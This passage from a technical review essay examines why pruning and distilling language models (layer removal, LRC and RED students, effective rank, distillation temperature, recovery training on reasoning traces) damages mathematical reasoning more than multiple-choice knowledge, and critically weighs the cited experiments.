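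To do that, the model has to trace the dependencies from the question back to the given numbers, much like following $h$ back to $a$. Written steps cannot help with this unless the model also writes down the plan, and the training solutions contained only the calculations. Ye and colleagues could also predict some of the model's mistakes from its internal vectors before it began to write. This is consistent with the large number of reasoning errors in the pruned Qwen, but the two findings come from very different models, and Ye and colleagues caution against applying their results directly to large models.

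A model can also do extra sequential work without writing, by running the same layers repeatedly. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* includes a proof that a looped transformer can simulate written reasoning, with one loop for each step. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) extends this idea by having a model refine a fixed set of internal vectors together over repeated passes, instead of generating one step after another. An ordinary pruned student has no such loop, so it can make up for missing layers only by writing more.

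### Do large models use their depth this way?

A model may have enough layers to combine intermediate results internally and still not do so. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) looked for signs that Llama 3.1 and Qwen models combine results this way in multi-step problems and found none.

Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer of the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much this changed what later layers added to the residual stream. The effect was large when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model and small when it was in the second half. Skipping a layer in either half changed the prediction for the current token by about the same amount. When they skipped layers only for the earlier tokens in a text, the layers in the second half made almost no difference to later tokens, apart from a few near the very top. This suggests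 that most layers in the second half don't work out intermediate results for later use.

Harder problems didn't shift the work to later layers. Csordás and colleagues found that the average depth of the influential layers stayed about the same across competition problems of varying difficulty and questions that combine different numbers of facts. They also trained linear maps to predict the internal vectors of Qwen2.5-14B from those of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model spread similar work over more layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) also reports that Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters under-use their depth, including versions trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces.

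These results rule out the simplest explanation, that each additional step of a problem requires another layer. They are weaker evidence against the possibility that each added layer doubles the number of hops a model can handle. In that case, going from two hops to four would take only one more layer, which would be hard to detect among 80 layers with 20 examples at each level. When a model writes out its solution, a harder problem may also require more steps without making each step much harder.

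Even if large models don't combine intermediate results in their later layers, removing those layers can still do harm. Csordás and colleagues find that the second half of the model mainly refines the probabilities for the next token. Small errors in these probabilities can leave a summary intact, because many different words would do. But to complete 32 × 6 = 192 correctly, the model has to give the digit 9 a higher probability than any other digit in that position. Removing a refining layer could therefore damage arithmetic without removing a step of reasoning. This may explain why arithmetic suffered when Qwen lost deep layers, but the experiments haven't tested it directly. In Llama, the layers whose removal did the most harm were near the middle, where Csordás and colleagues found the change from gathering information to refining predictions.

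How much a transformer uses its depth seems to depend on training. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics problems, later steps of a calculation used deeper layers. Fine-tuning a Llama model on mathematics mostly did not produce this pattern. Transformers can evidently learn to combine results across layers, but ordinary training on text may not lead them to do it much.

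### A model built shallow and a model cut shallow

The theory and the looped models concern networks trained at the depth they run at, whereas a pruned model was trained at a greater depth and then lost some of its layers. In the chain of assignments, every layer does the same lookup, so removing one only shortens the chain the model can follow. But trained layers are not interchangeable. A later layer may read from a part of the residual stream where the missing layer would have written an intermediate result, and get nothing useful.

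Most of the damage from a mild cut must come from disrupting a trained network, not from a limit on what a network of that depth can compute. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers by design and solves 89% of GSM8K. Llama 3.1 8B solves 79% with its full 32 layers and 63% after ReplaceMe cuts it to 28. Removing just one layer from Llama, if it is the wrong one, also causes a sharp drop, even though the 31 left are three more than Qwen has. Qwen and Llama differ in width and training data, but 28 layers are clearly enough for this test.

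The general language models that Saunshi and colleagues trained from scratch show the same contrast. Their 12-layer model scored 9% lower than their 24-layer model on word problems and 27% lower on closed-book questions. The shallower Llama student, which also had half the layers of its larger counterpart, had lost 65% on GSM8K and 10% on MMLU before instruction tuning. Cutting layers from a trained model therefore hurt mathematics far more than facts, while the model trained with fewer layers from the start lost relatively more on facts. The tests are not equivalent, since most of the word problems are easier than GSM8K and closed-book questions offer no options to guess from. Even so, if shallow networks were generally weak at mathematics, that weakness should appear in both comparisons.

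Depth does limit much shallower networks. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, a 4-layer model did worse than a smaller 16-layer one, and Merrill and Sabharwal's models handled much longer inputs as they grew from 6 layers to 24. Both experiments trained models at each depth instead of removing layers from a trained model, so the differences reflect what the models could learn. The limit also depends on the task, because a model that writes down its intermediate results needs fewer layers per token than one that has to find the answer in a single pass.

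The shallower Llama student, with 16 layers, falls between these cases. It solved 71% of GSM8K after instruction tuning, so 16 layers of that width are enough for most of these problems when the model writes out its working. Having too few layers therefore doesn't explain most of the student's shortfall before tuning.

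## How can a student that keeps all its layers still lose its reasoning?

A student can keep all its teacher's layers and still lose mathematical ability. He et al. tested students made with LRC, which narrows a teacher through learned projections. LRC-1.7B has the same 36 layers as its teacher, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, but a hidden size of 1,200 instead of 2,048. It averaged 61 over eight multiple-choice tests, level with SmolLM2-1.7B, which was trained from scratch on 550 times as many tokens. But on GSM8K, a math test, LRC-1.7B scored 9 and SmolLM2 scored 30. LRC-1.7B also scored 9 on MBPP and 1 on HumanEval, both coding tests.

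Hao and colleagues left mathematics and code out of their tests of LRC because rival models might have trained on synthetic data made for such tasks, and because later training can greatly improve both abilities. These concerns are reasonable, but as a result nobody checked whether the students could still work through a problem.

### Effective rank

He and colleagues trace the failure to a loss of variety in the student's internal vectors. With a hidden size of 1,200, the vectors for the tokens in a text could spread out in 1,200 independent directions, but they may lie mostly along a few. Effective rank measures how many directions they actually use. He and colleagues take their definition from Wei, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Diff-eRank*. They subtract the average vector, scale each vector to length 1 and compute the covariance matrix. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ give the amount of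 variation along each of $D$ perpendicular directions. Then

$$\mathrm{eRank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{j=1}^{D} p_j \ln p_j\Big), \qquad p_j = \frac{\lambda_j}{\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

The sum is the same entropy that measures uncertainty about the next token, applied here to each direction's share of the variation. With four directions, it works out as follows:

| Shares of the variation | Effective rank |
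|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4.00 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 2.56 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.18 |

The ordinary rank is 4 in every row, because no share is zero. LRC-1.7B had a much lower effective rank than its teacher in most layers.

### Why small random values favour a few directions

LRC's projections start from small random numbers. To see what this does, He and colleagues analysed a linear autoencoder, a much simpler network that narrows a set of vectors $X$ with one matrix, $Q$, and widens them again with another, $O$. Training minimises the error in the copy for $N$ tokens:

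$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2N}\,\|X - XQO\|_F^2$$

The singular values $\sigma_r$ of the product $QO$ measure how strongly the network passes on each direction. A value of 0 blocks a direction and a value of 1 preserves its strength. Assuming very small training steps and matrices that start in balance ($Q^\top Q = OO^\top$, which is nearly true when both are close to zero), He and colleagues prove that

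$$\frac{d\sigma_r}{dt} = 2\sigma_r\, u_r^\top \Sigma\,(v_r - \sigma_r u_r)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the data, and $u_r$ and $v_r$ are the input and output directions. While $\sigma_r$ is small, its growth is proportional to its own size. It also grows faster along directions in which the data vary more.

If $u_r$ and $v_r$ both equal an eigenvector of $\Sigma$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the equation simplifies to $d\sigma/dt = 2\lambda\sigma(1-\sigma)$. Two directions that both start at 0.01 then develop like this:

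| Time | $\sigma$ where $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\sigma$ where $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At time 10, the network copies one direction almost perfectly and the other barely at all. The proof establishes uneven growth, but in this example the imbalance is gone by time 50. It could still matter in practice, because real data vary very little along many directions, and training may end before the network learns those directions.

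He and colleagues ran such an autoencoder on 4,169 token vectors from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, narrowing each from 2,048 numbers to 1,200. The original vectors had an effective rank of 290. After 100 passes over the data, the narrowed vectors had an effective rank of 81 with a random start and 263 with the better start described below. The copying error was 1.24 with the random start and 0.08 with the better one, so the randomly started network may just have been less fully trained.

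Measurements in a real student, LRC-1.5B, partly match the theory. In one projection, the correlation between a singular value's size and its growth was 0.89 between training steps 20,000 and 40,000. It then fell to about zero and reached −0.67 between steps 180,000 and 200,000, so the smaller values were catching up. He and colleagues argue that the early imbalance had already caused much of the damage by then.

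Hao and colleagues had also examined the singular values of an LRC projection and concluded that it did not collapse. The median singular value rose from 28% of the largest after a tenth of training to 43% at the end. A projection with fairly even singular values can still produce vectors of low effective rank, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other. But Hao and colleagues' measurements make it less likely that a few singular values dominate throughout training.

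### When tokens become hard to tell apart

Low effective rank could harm reasoning by making different tokens look alike to the model. For a text of $N$ tokens, He and colleagues prove that at least one pair of vectors must have an absolute cosine similarity of

$$\rho \ge \sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\left(\frac{N}{\mathrm{eRank}}-1\right)}$$

At an effective rank of 1, all the vectors are either identical or exact opposites, so the model can make at most two different predictions in the whole text. At realistic effective ranks, the guaranteed minimum similarity between the two most similar vectors is too low to make the model confuse two tokens. For 4,169 tokens, this minimum is 0.06 at an effective rank of 290 and rises only to 0.11 at an effective rank of 81.

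A further theorem limits how different the closest predictions can be, measured by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For example, predictions of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 for three tokens differ from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 by a distance of 0.10. The distance can never exceed 1, but the theorem's limit includes a factor of half the square root of the vocabulary size, which is about 195 for this Qwen model. Unless the output matrix is extremely small, the limit is far above 1 at these ranks and so doesn't restrict the predictions.

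For real models, the evidence is therefore a correlation. He and colleagues calculated the effective rank and the smallest distance between two tokens' predictions at each layer in the teacher, in LRC-1.7B and in their improved student, and found a correlation of 0.74 between the two measures. The correlation comes from a handful of text samples, and neighbouring layers of one model are not independent observations, so it doesn't show that low effective rank causes the confusion.

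One example shows what such confusion might look like. A tree is 5 feet tall and grows 4 inches a month, and the model has to give its height in two years. The LRC student correctly converted 5 feet to 60 inches and calculated 96 inches of growth, but then multiplied 96 by 12 instead of adding the 60. When choosing the operation, it gave multiplication a probability of 50% and addition 20%, whereas the improved student gave addition 97%. The vectors for different steps of the solution were also more alike in the LRC student, with an average cosine similarity of 0.40, compared with 0.13 in the improved student. Losing track of the 60 was not the LRC student's only problem, since it also got the multiplication wrong, writing 1,192 instead of 1,152.

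### Starting from the teacher's own channels

The remedy from He and colleagues, Reasoning-preserved Efficient Distillation (RED), changes how the projections are initialized. They run 15 texts through the teacher, score each channel by its average absolute activation across the layers, and keep the highest-scoring ones. Each projection starts as a matrix that only selects those channels, as in Minitron's trimming, and is then trained on the same data as in LRC.

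A selection matrix gives every kept direction a singular value of exactly 1, so all of them start out equally strong. He and colleagues prove that the rate of change of these values is zero at the first instant of training. The proof doesn't cover the rest of training, but the values stayed even in the layer they examined. The choice of texts used to select channels matters little. With fifteen texts from another dataset, 83% of the selected channels were the same. Two other ways of scoring channels gave almost the same GSM8K result.

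The table gives scores for LRC and RED students of the same shape:

| Teacher | Student size | General average, LRC | General average, RED | GSM8K, LRC | GSM8K, RED | HumanEval, LRC | HumanEval, RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 59 | 61 | 21 | 44 | 0 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.7B | 61 | 64 | 9 | 42 | 1 | 16 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.7B | 53 | 56 | 9 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4B | 69 | 69 | 34 | 49 | 7 | 23 |
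| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 4B | 61 | 64 | 15 | 27 | 5 | 16 |

General averages rose by at most 3 points, while GSM8K scores rose by 6 to 33. He and colleagues don't report the teachers' own GSM8K scores, which would show how much is still missing. Sreenivas and colleagues measured 48.6 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, also with five solved examples in the prompt. Relative to that score, the LRC student kept 31% of its teacher's performance and the RED student 56%. NVIDIA's narrower student of the same teacher kept 85%, though it was somewhat larger and trained on five times as many tokens.

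For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Shrestha and colleagues measured 89, which puts retention at 38% for LRC and 55% for RED. Von Rad and colleagues had found a much smaller loss, with an LRC student of the same teacher retaining 74%. LRC-4B is publicly available with and without instruction tuning, and He and colleagues tested the version without it, which may explain some of the difference.

### The temperature of distillation

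The comparison between LRC and RED changed the distillation temperature as well as the starting values. LRC used a temperature of 40 and RED used 1, the setting that Muralidharan and colleagues had found best for Minitron. He and colleagues also trained the 1.5B students with each combination:

| Starting values | Temperature | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (LRC) | 1 | 25 | 5 |
| Random (LRC) | 40 | 50 | 4 |
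| Selected channels (RED) | 1 | 50 | 44 |
| Selected channels (RED) | 40 | 52 | 8 |

At a temperature of 40, the better start raised the GSM8K score only from 4 to 8. At a temperature of 1, the randomly started student failed to learn and scored at chance on MMLU. The large gain in mathematics therefore required both the better start and the lower temperature. Plausibly, starting from the selected channels makes it possible to train at a low temperature, and the low temperature preserves mathematical ability.

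A temperature of 40 hides nearly all of the teacher's confidence. If the logits for two digits differ by 10, the teacher gives one digit about 22,000 times the probability of the other at a temperature of 1, but only 1.28 times at a temperature of 40. He et al. suggest that multi-step reasoning depends on such sharp distinctions.

The high temperature may also have weakened the distillation loss. A temperature of 40 shrinks the loss's training signal by a factor of about 1,600 without the $T^2$ correction that Hinton and colleagues used. He and colleagues' formula doesn't include this correction. If their code follows the formula, the student at that temperature learned very little from the teacher's probabilities and learned mostly from next-token prediction and from matching the teacher's activations.

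The score of 4 for LRC-1.5B also differs from the 21 in the main results. The 21 comes from the public model released by Hao and colleagues, and the 4 from a version that He and colleagues trained on the same data. At this size, RED therefore leads the public model by 23 points and the retrained one by 40. The retrained model's score was also unstable, reaching 13 after 8.65 billion tokens and falling back to 4 by 10 billion, while RED's rose steadily from 27 to 44.

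Both versions of LRC-1.5B scored 50 on MMLU. When Hao and colleagues repeated their own training with a different random seed, the average over nine multiple-choice tests changed by only 0.2 points. So a method can look reproducible on multiple-choice tests even when its mathematics scores differ fivefold.

### Is low effective rank the cause?

He et al. don't report the effective rank of the RED student trained at a temperature of 40. If it was high, low rank cannot explain that student's score of 8 on GSM8K.

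Another of their experiments separates the effect of equal singular values from the effect of keeping the teacher's channels. They initialized LRC's projections as random orthogonal matrices, whose singular values are all equal but which don't preserve those channels. The GSM8K score rose to 30, compared with 21 for the public LRC model and 44 for RED. Uneven singular values are therefore probably part of the problem, but keeping the teacher's channels improves the score a lot further.

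A higher effective rank isn't always better, either. In the autoencoder, a penalty that pushed the projections towards orthogonality raised the effective rank of the copied vectors from 67 to 173, but the copying error also rose, from 1.24 to 1.52. In *Breaking the Geometric Bottleneck*, Thayani (2026) found a larger conflict between effective rank and accuracy in small image classifiers distilled from a vision model. An added training objective raised effective rank from 17 to 41 but lowered accuracy from 72% to 54%, because it pushed apart images of the same class.

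Effective rank can fall while a language model's ability improves. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked effective rank in the OLMo and Pythia models during training. It dropped at first, rose for a time, then fell again as test performance improved. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a common way to train mathematical reasoning, also lowered it. Wei and colleagues treat a large drop from the untrained state as a sign of quality, because the drop was generally larger in bigger and more accurate models.

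Another experiment by Li and colleagues shows how much damage a true collapse would do. When they kept only the 50 strongest directions in a 7B model's vectors, its accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, fell from 97% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Removing those 50 directions and keeping the rest left accuracy at 97%, so multiple-choice knowledge also depends on the many weaker directions. LRC-1.7B cannot have lost most of those weaker directions, because it still scored 94% on SciQ after instruction tuning.

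Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't seem to reverse the change. After LRC-1.5B trained on 0.2 billion tokens of conversation, its effective rank was still well below the teacher's and its GSM8K score had fallen from 21 to 18. *GRRR* (2026) reports that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning barely change the singular values of a model's weight matrices, though these differ from the effective rank of its vectors.

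### A minimum width for distillation

The argument about LRC concerns how a student uses its width, whereas Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, ask how much a given width can hold. They start from superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature might be "this text is French" or something much narrower. A space of 1,000 dimensions has only 1,000 perpendicular directions, but a network can fit in more features by using directions that overlap slightly. This works if few features are active at once, so that they rarely interfere.

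Let $\alpha$ be the share of the time that a typical feature is inactive. Sarkar and Deka take from the theory of compressed sensing an estimate of the number of features that fit in each dimension:

$$g(\alpha) = \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)\,\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

If each feature is active 1% of the time, about 22 fit per dimension. The formula makes sense only for rarely active features, since it gives an infinite capacity when features are always active. A student with hidden size $d_S$ then has room for $F_S = d_S\, g(\alpha)$ of the teacher's $F$ features. If it keeps the most important ones, and if the hidden size is the main bottleneck, its loss cannot fall below

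$$L^*(d_S) = \sum_{i=F_S+1}^{F} I_i\, \mathbb{E}[x_i^2]$$

where $I_i$ is a feature's importance and $x_i$ its activation. The student pays for every feature it has no room for.

Sarkar and Deka tested this on Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers and a hidden size of 1,024. To count its features, they trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. In layer 12 they found 28,665 features, each active about 0.8% of the time on average. These would need a width of 1,065, slightly more than the teacher has. They then distilled the model into five students, all with 24 layers. The last column shows the prediction after they fitted two constants, multiplying it by 8.97 and adding 0.623:

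| Hidden size | Parameters | Features that fit | Predicted floor | Observed loss | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18M | 3,446 | 0.0795 | 1.320 | 1.336 |
| 256 | 45M | 6,892 | 0.0400 | 1.008 | 0.982 |
| 512 | 127M | 13,784 | 0.0111 | 0.733 | 0.723 |
| 768 | 247M | 20,676 | 0.0016 | 0.652 | 0.637 |
| 1,024 | 405M | 27,568 | 0.0001 | 0.586 | 0.624 |

The predicted order is right, and the fitted prediction explains 99.3% of the variation in the observed loss, but the fit has two constants and only five data points. Before fitting, the predicted floor falls by a factor of about 800 from the narrowest student to the widest, while the observed loss falls by a factor of 2.3. A simple power law in the width, with three constants and no information about features, fits slightly better. The narrower students also have far fewer parameters, so the experiment doesn't isolate the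 effect of width.

The widest student has the same shape as the teacher, so copying the teacher's weights would bring its loss to zero. Sarkar and Deka describe its remaining loss of 0.586 as an architectural baseline, but it must come from training. Each student was trained on only about half a billion tokens, and another 10,000 steps lowered the narrowest student's loss by 2.8%. The losses are therefore better described as results at one training budget than as the lowest each student could reach.

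### Why reasoning more than knowledge?

The minimum-width theorem cannot explain why LRC students fail at mathematics. LRC-1.7B and RED-1.7B have the same teacher, number of layers and hidden size, so the theorem sets the same limit for both. LRC-1.7B scored 9 on GSM8K and RED-1.7B scored 42, so a hidden size of 1,200 is evidently enough for much better mathematics than LRC achieved.

The theorem predicts that a student will lose the least important features. These could just as well include rare facts, so the theorem doesn't predict that reasoning will be lost first either. Sarkar and Deka didn't test reasoning, but they did check whether a simple classifier could still recognise six broad concepts, such as legal text or French, from a student's internal vectors. Even at a width of 128, with room for only 12% of the teacher's features, accuracy changed by an average of 1.3 points. This suggests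 that the student retained broad topics, but the test didn't cover specific facts or calculations.

To explain the difference, He et al. suggest that a model with blurred vectors may still rank the right option first among four, but has to keep many intermediate results apart to write out a solution. This explanation fits the tree example, but it is partly about test format, because only their reasoning tests require a written answer.

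A small experiment by Hao and colleagues suggests that LRC students also get worse at recalling facts when they have to produce the answer themselves. On questions such as who was the first emperor of Rome, the teacher scored 85% and the student 48%, or 56% of the teacher's score. That is a much larger loss than the multiple-choice averages suggest. Switching off the 50 MLP neurons that were most active in the teacher on these questions lowered the teacher's score by 27%, and switching off the same neurons in the student lowered its score by 31%. LRC had therefore preserved some of the teacher's mechanism for recalling facts, but it worked much less well in the student.

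The temperature experiment comes closest to showing a selective loss of reasoning. Two RED students with the same starting weights and training data scored 50 and 52 on MMLU, but 44 and 8 on GSM8K. Testing both on short factual questions without answer choices would show whether the high temperature damaged the student's multi-step reasoning in particular or its ability to write any answer itself.

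## How much reasoning does further training bring back?

The shallower Llama student solved 17% of GSM8K after distillation and 71% after NVIDIA tuned it, so a pruned model's score depends heavily on later training. Shrestha and colleagues measured how much of the lost performance a developer without NVIDIA's resources could restore. They removed about a quarter of the layers from four instruction-tuned models and retrained each on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. To save memory, they used QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores each frozen weight in four bits.

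### Answers from the unpruned model

Shrestha and colleagues trained the pruned model on answers written by the unpruned model. They took the prompts from public instruction sets and discarded the answers that came with them. Some runs used about 50,000 prompts from Alpaca, and others used about 90,000 from Dolci, a newer set. They kept the unpruned model's wrong answers because they wanted the pruned model to reproduce its behaviour.

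The table gives retention after training on Dolci prompts, with layers chosen by block influence. MBPP+ and HumanEval+ test coding, and XSUM tests news summarization.

| Model and source of the answers | Classification, 7 tests | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolci | 88% | 47% | 44% | 31% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, self-generated | 90% | 76% | 63% | 39% | 75% |
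| Gemma 2 2B, self-generated | 86% | 26% | 39% | 30% | 88% |
| Mistral 7B, self-generated | 82% | 40% | 51% | 72% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, self-generated | 81% | 33% | 28% | 40% | 86% |

For Llama, self-generated answers raised average retention on the four generative tests from 32% to 63%. More than half of that gain came from summarisation. On mathematics and code alone, the average rose from 41% to 59%.

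Llama's 90% on classification falls to about 84% after correcting for guessing, which is still far above its results on mathematics and code. But generative tasks do not all recover together. Mistral regained most of its MBPP+ score, which was only about 13% to begin with, and almost none of its summarisation score, while Gemma did the reverse.

Llama recovered better when fewer layers were removed. It retained 93% of its GSM8K score after losing three layers, 82% after losing six and 76% after losing eight, and ran 13%, 23% and 30% faster, respectively. Coding performance declined sooner, with the MBPP+ score already down to 56% of its original value after the loss of three layers.

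### More data, more trainable weights and rewards

To test whether the students needed mathematics rather than general instructions, Shrestha and colleagues had each unpruned model write eight solutions to every GSM8K training problem. They then trained all the weights of each model's pruned version on about 54,000 of these solutions for two epochs. For comparison, the last column gives the scores from QLoRA and general Dolci prompts.

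| GSM8K score | Unpruned | After the cut | Best after training on GSM8K solutions | After training on general prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3 | 0.9 | 51.5 | 60.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.4 | 2.1 | 65.2 | 51.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1 | | 11.3 | 18.2 |

They conclude that even favourable training does not restore the original performance. But the training was evidently not favourable for Llama and Mistral, since both did better with general prompts and a method that needs less compute. One possible reason is that the general prompts were more varied. The Dolci runs used about 90,000 different prompts, while the GSM8K runs repeated about 7,500 problems many times. The best scores in the table therefore reflect particular training recipes, not the most that a model with a quarter fewer layers can learn.

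Wrong solutions in the training data explain little of the shortfall for Qwen and Llama, whose solutions were 94% and 86% correct. Mistral's solutions were only 43% correct, which may have contributed to its student's shortfall.

A larger budget helped mathematics much more than the averages suggest. These are scores for Qwen without the seven layers ranked lowest by block influence:

| Recovery training on self-generated answers | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSUM | Average retention |
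|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QLoRA, 90,000 answers | 29.4 | 20.7 | 31.5 | 17.5 | 47% |
| All weights, same answers | 41.5 | 22.0 | 31.0 | 15.8 | 48% |
| QLoRA, a million answers | 47.9 | 29.9 | 20.6 | 14.5 | 48% |

Average retention barely changed, so Shrestha and colleagues infer that neither QLoRA nor the amount of data caused the gap. But ten times as much data raised GSM8K retention from 33% to 54%, and the average stayed flat because MBPP+ and summarisation got worse. These figures show no sign that the gains in mathematics had levelled off.

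An appendix reports adding reinforcement learning to models that had already trained on self-generated answers. The model attempts GSM8K problems, a program checks the final number, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Qwen's retention rose from 33% to 42%. Mistral's rose from 40% to 61%, and its score of 28.5 was far above the 11.3 from imitating GSM8K solutions, though this version had lost seven layers instead of eight. A reward for correct answers may suit Mistral better because more than half of the solutions it would otherwise copy were wrong. However, Mistral's score held up for about 1,500 training steps and then fell sharply.

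Recovery training also brought back about half of the lost ability to do simple arithmetic. On the test that asks for a single digit, average accuracy had fallen from 72.5% to 29%, and training on self-generated answers raised it to 51.1%. Qwen regained 37 points on this test and 37 when it had to write out an answer. The same training data raised Qwen's accuracy at choosing closing brackets only from 40% to 49.5%, which is close to guessing, compared with 85% before pruning.

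### Two scores for one shallow model

Shrestha and colleagues also retested NVIDIA's shallower Llama student and measured 23.9 on GSM8K. Sreenivas and colleagues had reported 71.1. The two results start from the same distilled weights and differ in what came next:

| Training | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Distillation on 94 billion tokens | 16.8 |
| The same, then self-generated answers to Dolci prompts | 23.9 |
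| The same distillation, then mathematics and code, instructions and two rounds of preference optimisation | 71.1 |

NVIDIA released the distilled student without the later tuning. The retest replaced NVIDIA's specialised tuning with a short round of general tuning. Scoring is unlikely to explain much of the difference, because the unpruned, tuned Llama scored 79.3 in the retest's set-up, close to the 83.8 NVIDIA reported.

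The 49.2% retention also reported for the retest makes the student look better than its score warrants, because it uses the untuned Llama's 48.6 as the baseline. Measured against the 79.3 that Shrestha and colleagues use for their other Llama students, retention is 30%.

Llama with 16 layers scored 23.9 on school arithmetic problems, leaving most unsolved, even after distillation on 94 billion tokens of general text and brief tuning. Llama with 24 layers scored 60.1 after the same kind of brief tuning and no large-scale distillation. The distillation did not undo the damage from removing eight more layers, although part of the difference arises because the 24-layer version came from the instruction-tuned Llama and the 16-layer one from the base model.

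NVIDIA's score shows that suitable tuning can teach this skill to a 16-layer model, but it is weaker evidence that reasoning in general came back. Although the tuning also covered code, the student scored only 42.7 on HumanEval, compared with 72.6 for the tuned teacher. It is also unclear which stage produced the improvement, because the published scores come from before the first stage and after the last.

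The arithmetic test fits this reading. When NVIDIA removed half of Llama's layers, the model's accuracy on arithmetic problems with single-digit answers fell from 58% to 13%. Shrestha and colleagues found that it had not recovered after distillation and their own tuning, though they did not test NVIDIA's tuned version. A model that solves 71% of GSM8K must calculate fairly reliably when it writes out its work, but it may still be poor at finding an answer in one step.

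### Probabilities on general text, or worked solutions?

NVIDIA's distillation gave the student the teacher's full probabilities at every token, so a lack of detail in the targets cannot be the main reason for the student's weak mathematics. The training text is a more likely cause. Most tokens in general text do not belong to a calculation, and because the loss is an average over all tokens, a digit that decides the answer to a problem counts no more than a comma. Distillation also did not close the gap between the two student shapes. Sreenivas and colleagues found that the narrower student started with a lower loss than the shallower one and stayed ahead throughout the 94 billion tokens of training.

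Training on reasoning traces concentrates on worked solutions. In the best-known case, from January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained smaller models on text written with its reasoning model R1. R1 has 671 billion parameters and its students have between 1.5 and 70 billion, according to Srivastava and colleagues. In later tests by Jing and colleagues, the 7B student scored about 93 on MATH-500, so a student can learn strong mathematics from the teacher's text without access to its probabilities.

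But DeepSeek's students started as Qwen and Llama models that had all their layers and extensive earlier training by other companies, rather than as models cut out of R1. The evidence for models with missing layers is less encouraging. When Wang and colleagues removed two or three layers from Qwen3-8B, training on 10,000 traces stopped most of the endless repetition but did not restore the original accuracy. Nobody has yet published a comparison of logit distillation with training on traces at DeepSeek's scale for a heavily cut student.

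#### Relearning one kind of problem

Retraining on worked solutions from a narrow source can also restore only a narrow range of abilities. Srivastava and colleagues' survey included pruned models, most of which had been retrained on GSM8K. One was a version of Llama 3.1 8B with two of every four weights set to zero. It scored 51.9 on GSM8K, compared with 83.5 for the original. On science and commonsense questions, such pruned models often wrote nonsense unrelated to the question.

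The recovered skill was brittle even on tests based on GSM8K. On GSM-Plus, which alters GSM8K problems to expose models' weaknesses, the original Llama scored 20% lower than on GSM8K and the pruned one 32% lower. On MR-GSM8K, which tests whether models can check worked solutions, the original scored 24.2 and the pruned model zero. Some of this may come from the tuning rather than the pruning, since an intact model trained on a single dataset can also get worse at other tasks. The pruning also did not make these models shallower or narrower.

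Recovery can look very good when a small, specialised model is tested on the same kind of problems it was trained on. In *Efficient Mathematical Reasoning Models via Dynamic Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Yu, Meng and colleagues (2025) removed 30% of the attention heads from a 125-million-parameter model that turns Chinese school maths problems into equations. They pruned gradually and distilled as they went, using each student as the next teacher. This removed 19% of the model's parameters but lowered its accuracy only from 84.4% to 83.7%. The training and test problems came from the same collection, Math23k. After a slightly milder cut, accuracy fell by 0.3 points on problems with one or two operations and by 0.7 points on those with five or more operations or several levels of nesting.

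### When long traces hurt a small student

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* that students with 3 billion parameters or fewer did not consistently gain from long traces or from larger teachers. Mixing long traces with short ones, or solutions from a large teacher with solutions from a smaller one, taught small students better than one kind of data alone. Mistral had a similar problem with its 3B Ministral model, which wrote repetitive and sometimes endless answers after training on traces.

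The finding suggests that a developer who prunes a model should match the traces to what remains of it. It does not show how, because Li and colleagues grouped their students by total size, and a small student can have few layers or narrow ones.

What do small students take from long traces, if not better answers? Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, made teachers that think to different degrees by mixing the weights of two models:

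$$\theta_T(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_R + \lambda\,\theta_I$$

Here $\theta_R$ is a reasoning model and $\theta_I$ is a model from the same family that answers briefly. As $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, the teacher's solutions get shorter, and at some point it abruptly stops writing a separate reasoning trace. Kim and colleagues built three such pairs, with six values of $\lambda$ for each. They trained three students with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on the teachers' correct solutions to competition problems.

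The students trained with LoRA. At the size the researchers chose, the change $\Delta W$ that it makes to each weight matrix can push a layer's output in at most 16 directions. Students of teachers that still wrote traces shared about five to eight of these directions. The researchers put the shared directions into the columns of a matrix $V$ and deleted them from the change:

$$\Delta W' = (I - VV^\top)\,\Delta W$$

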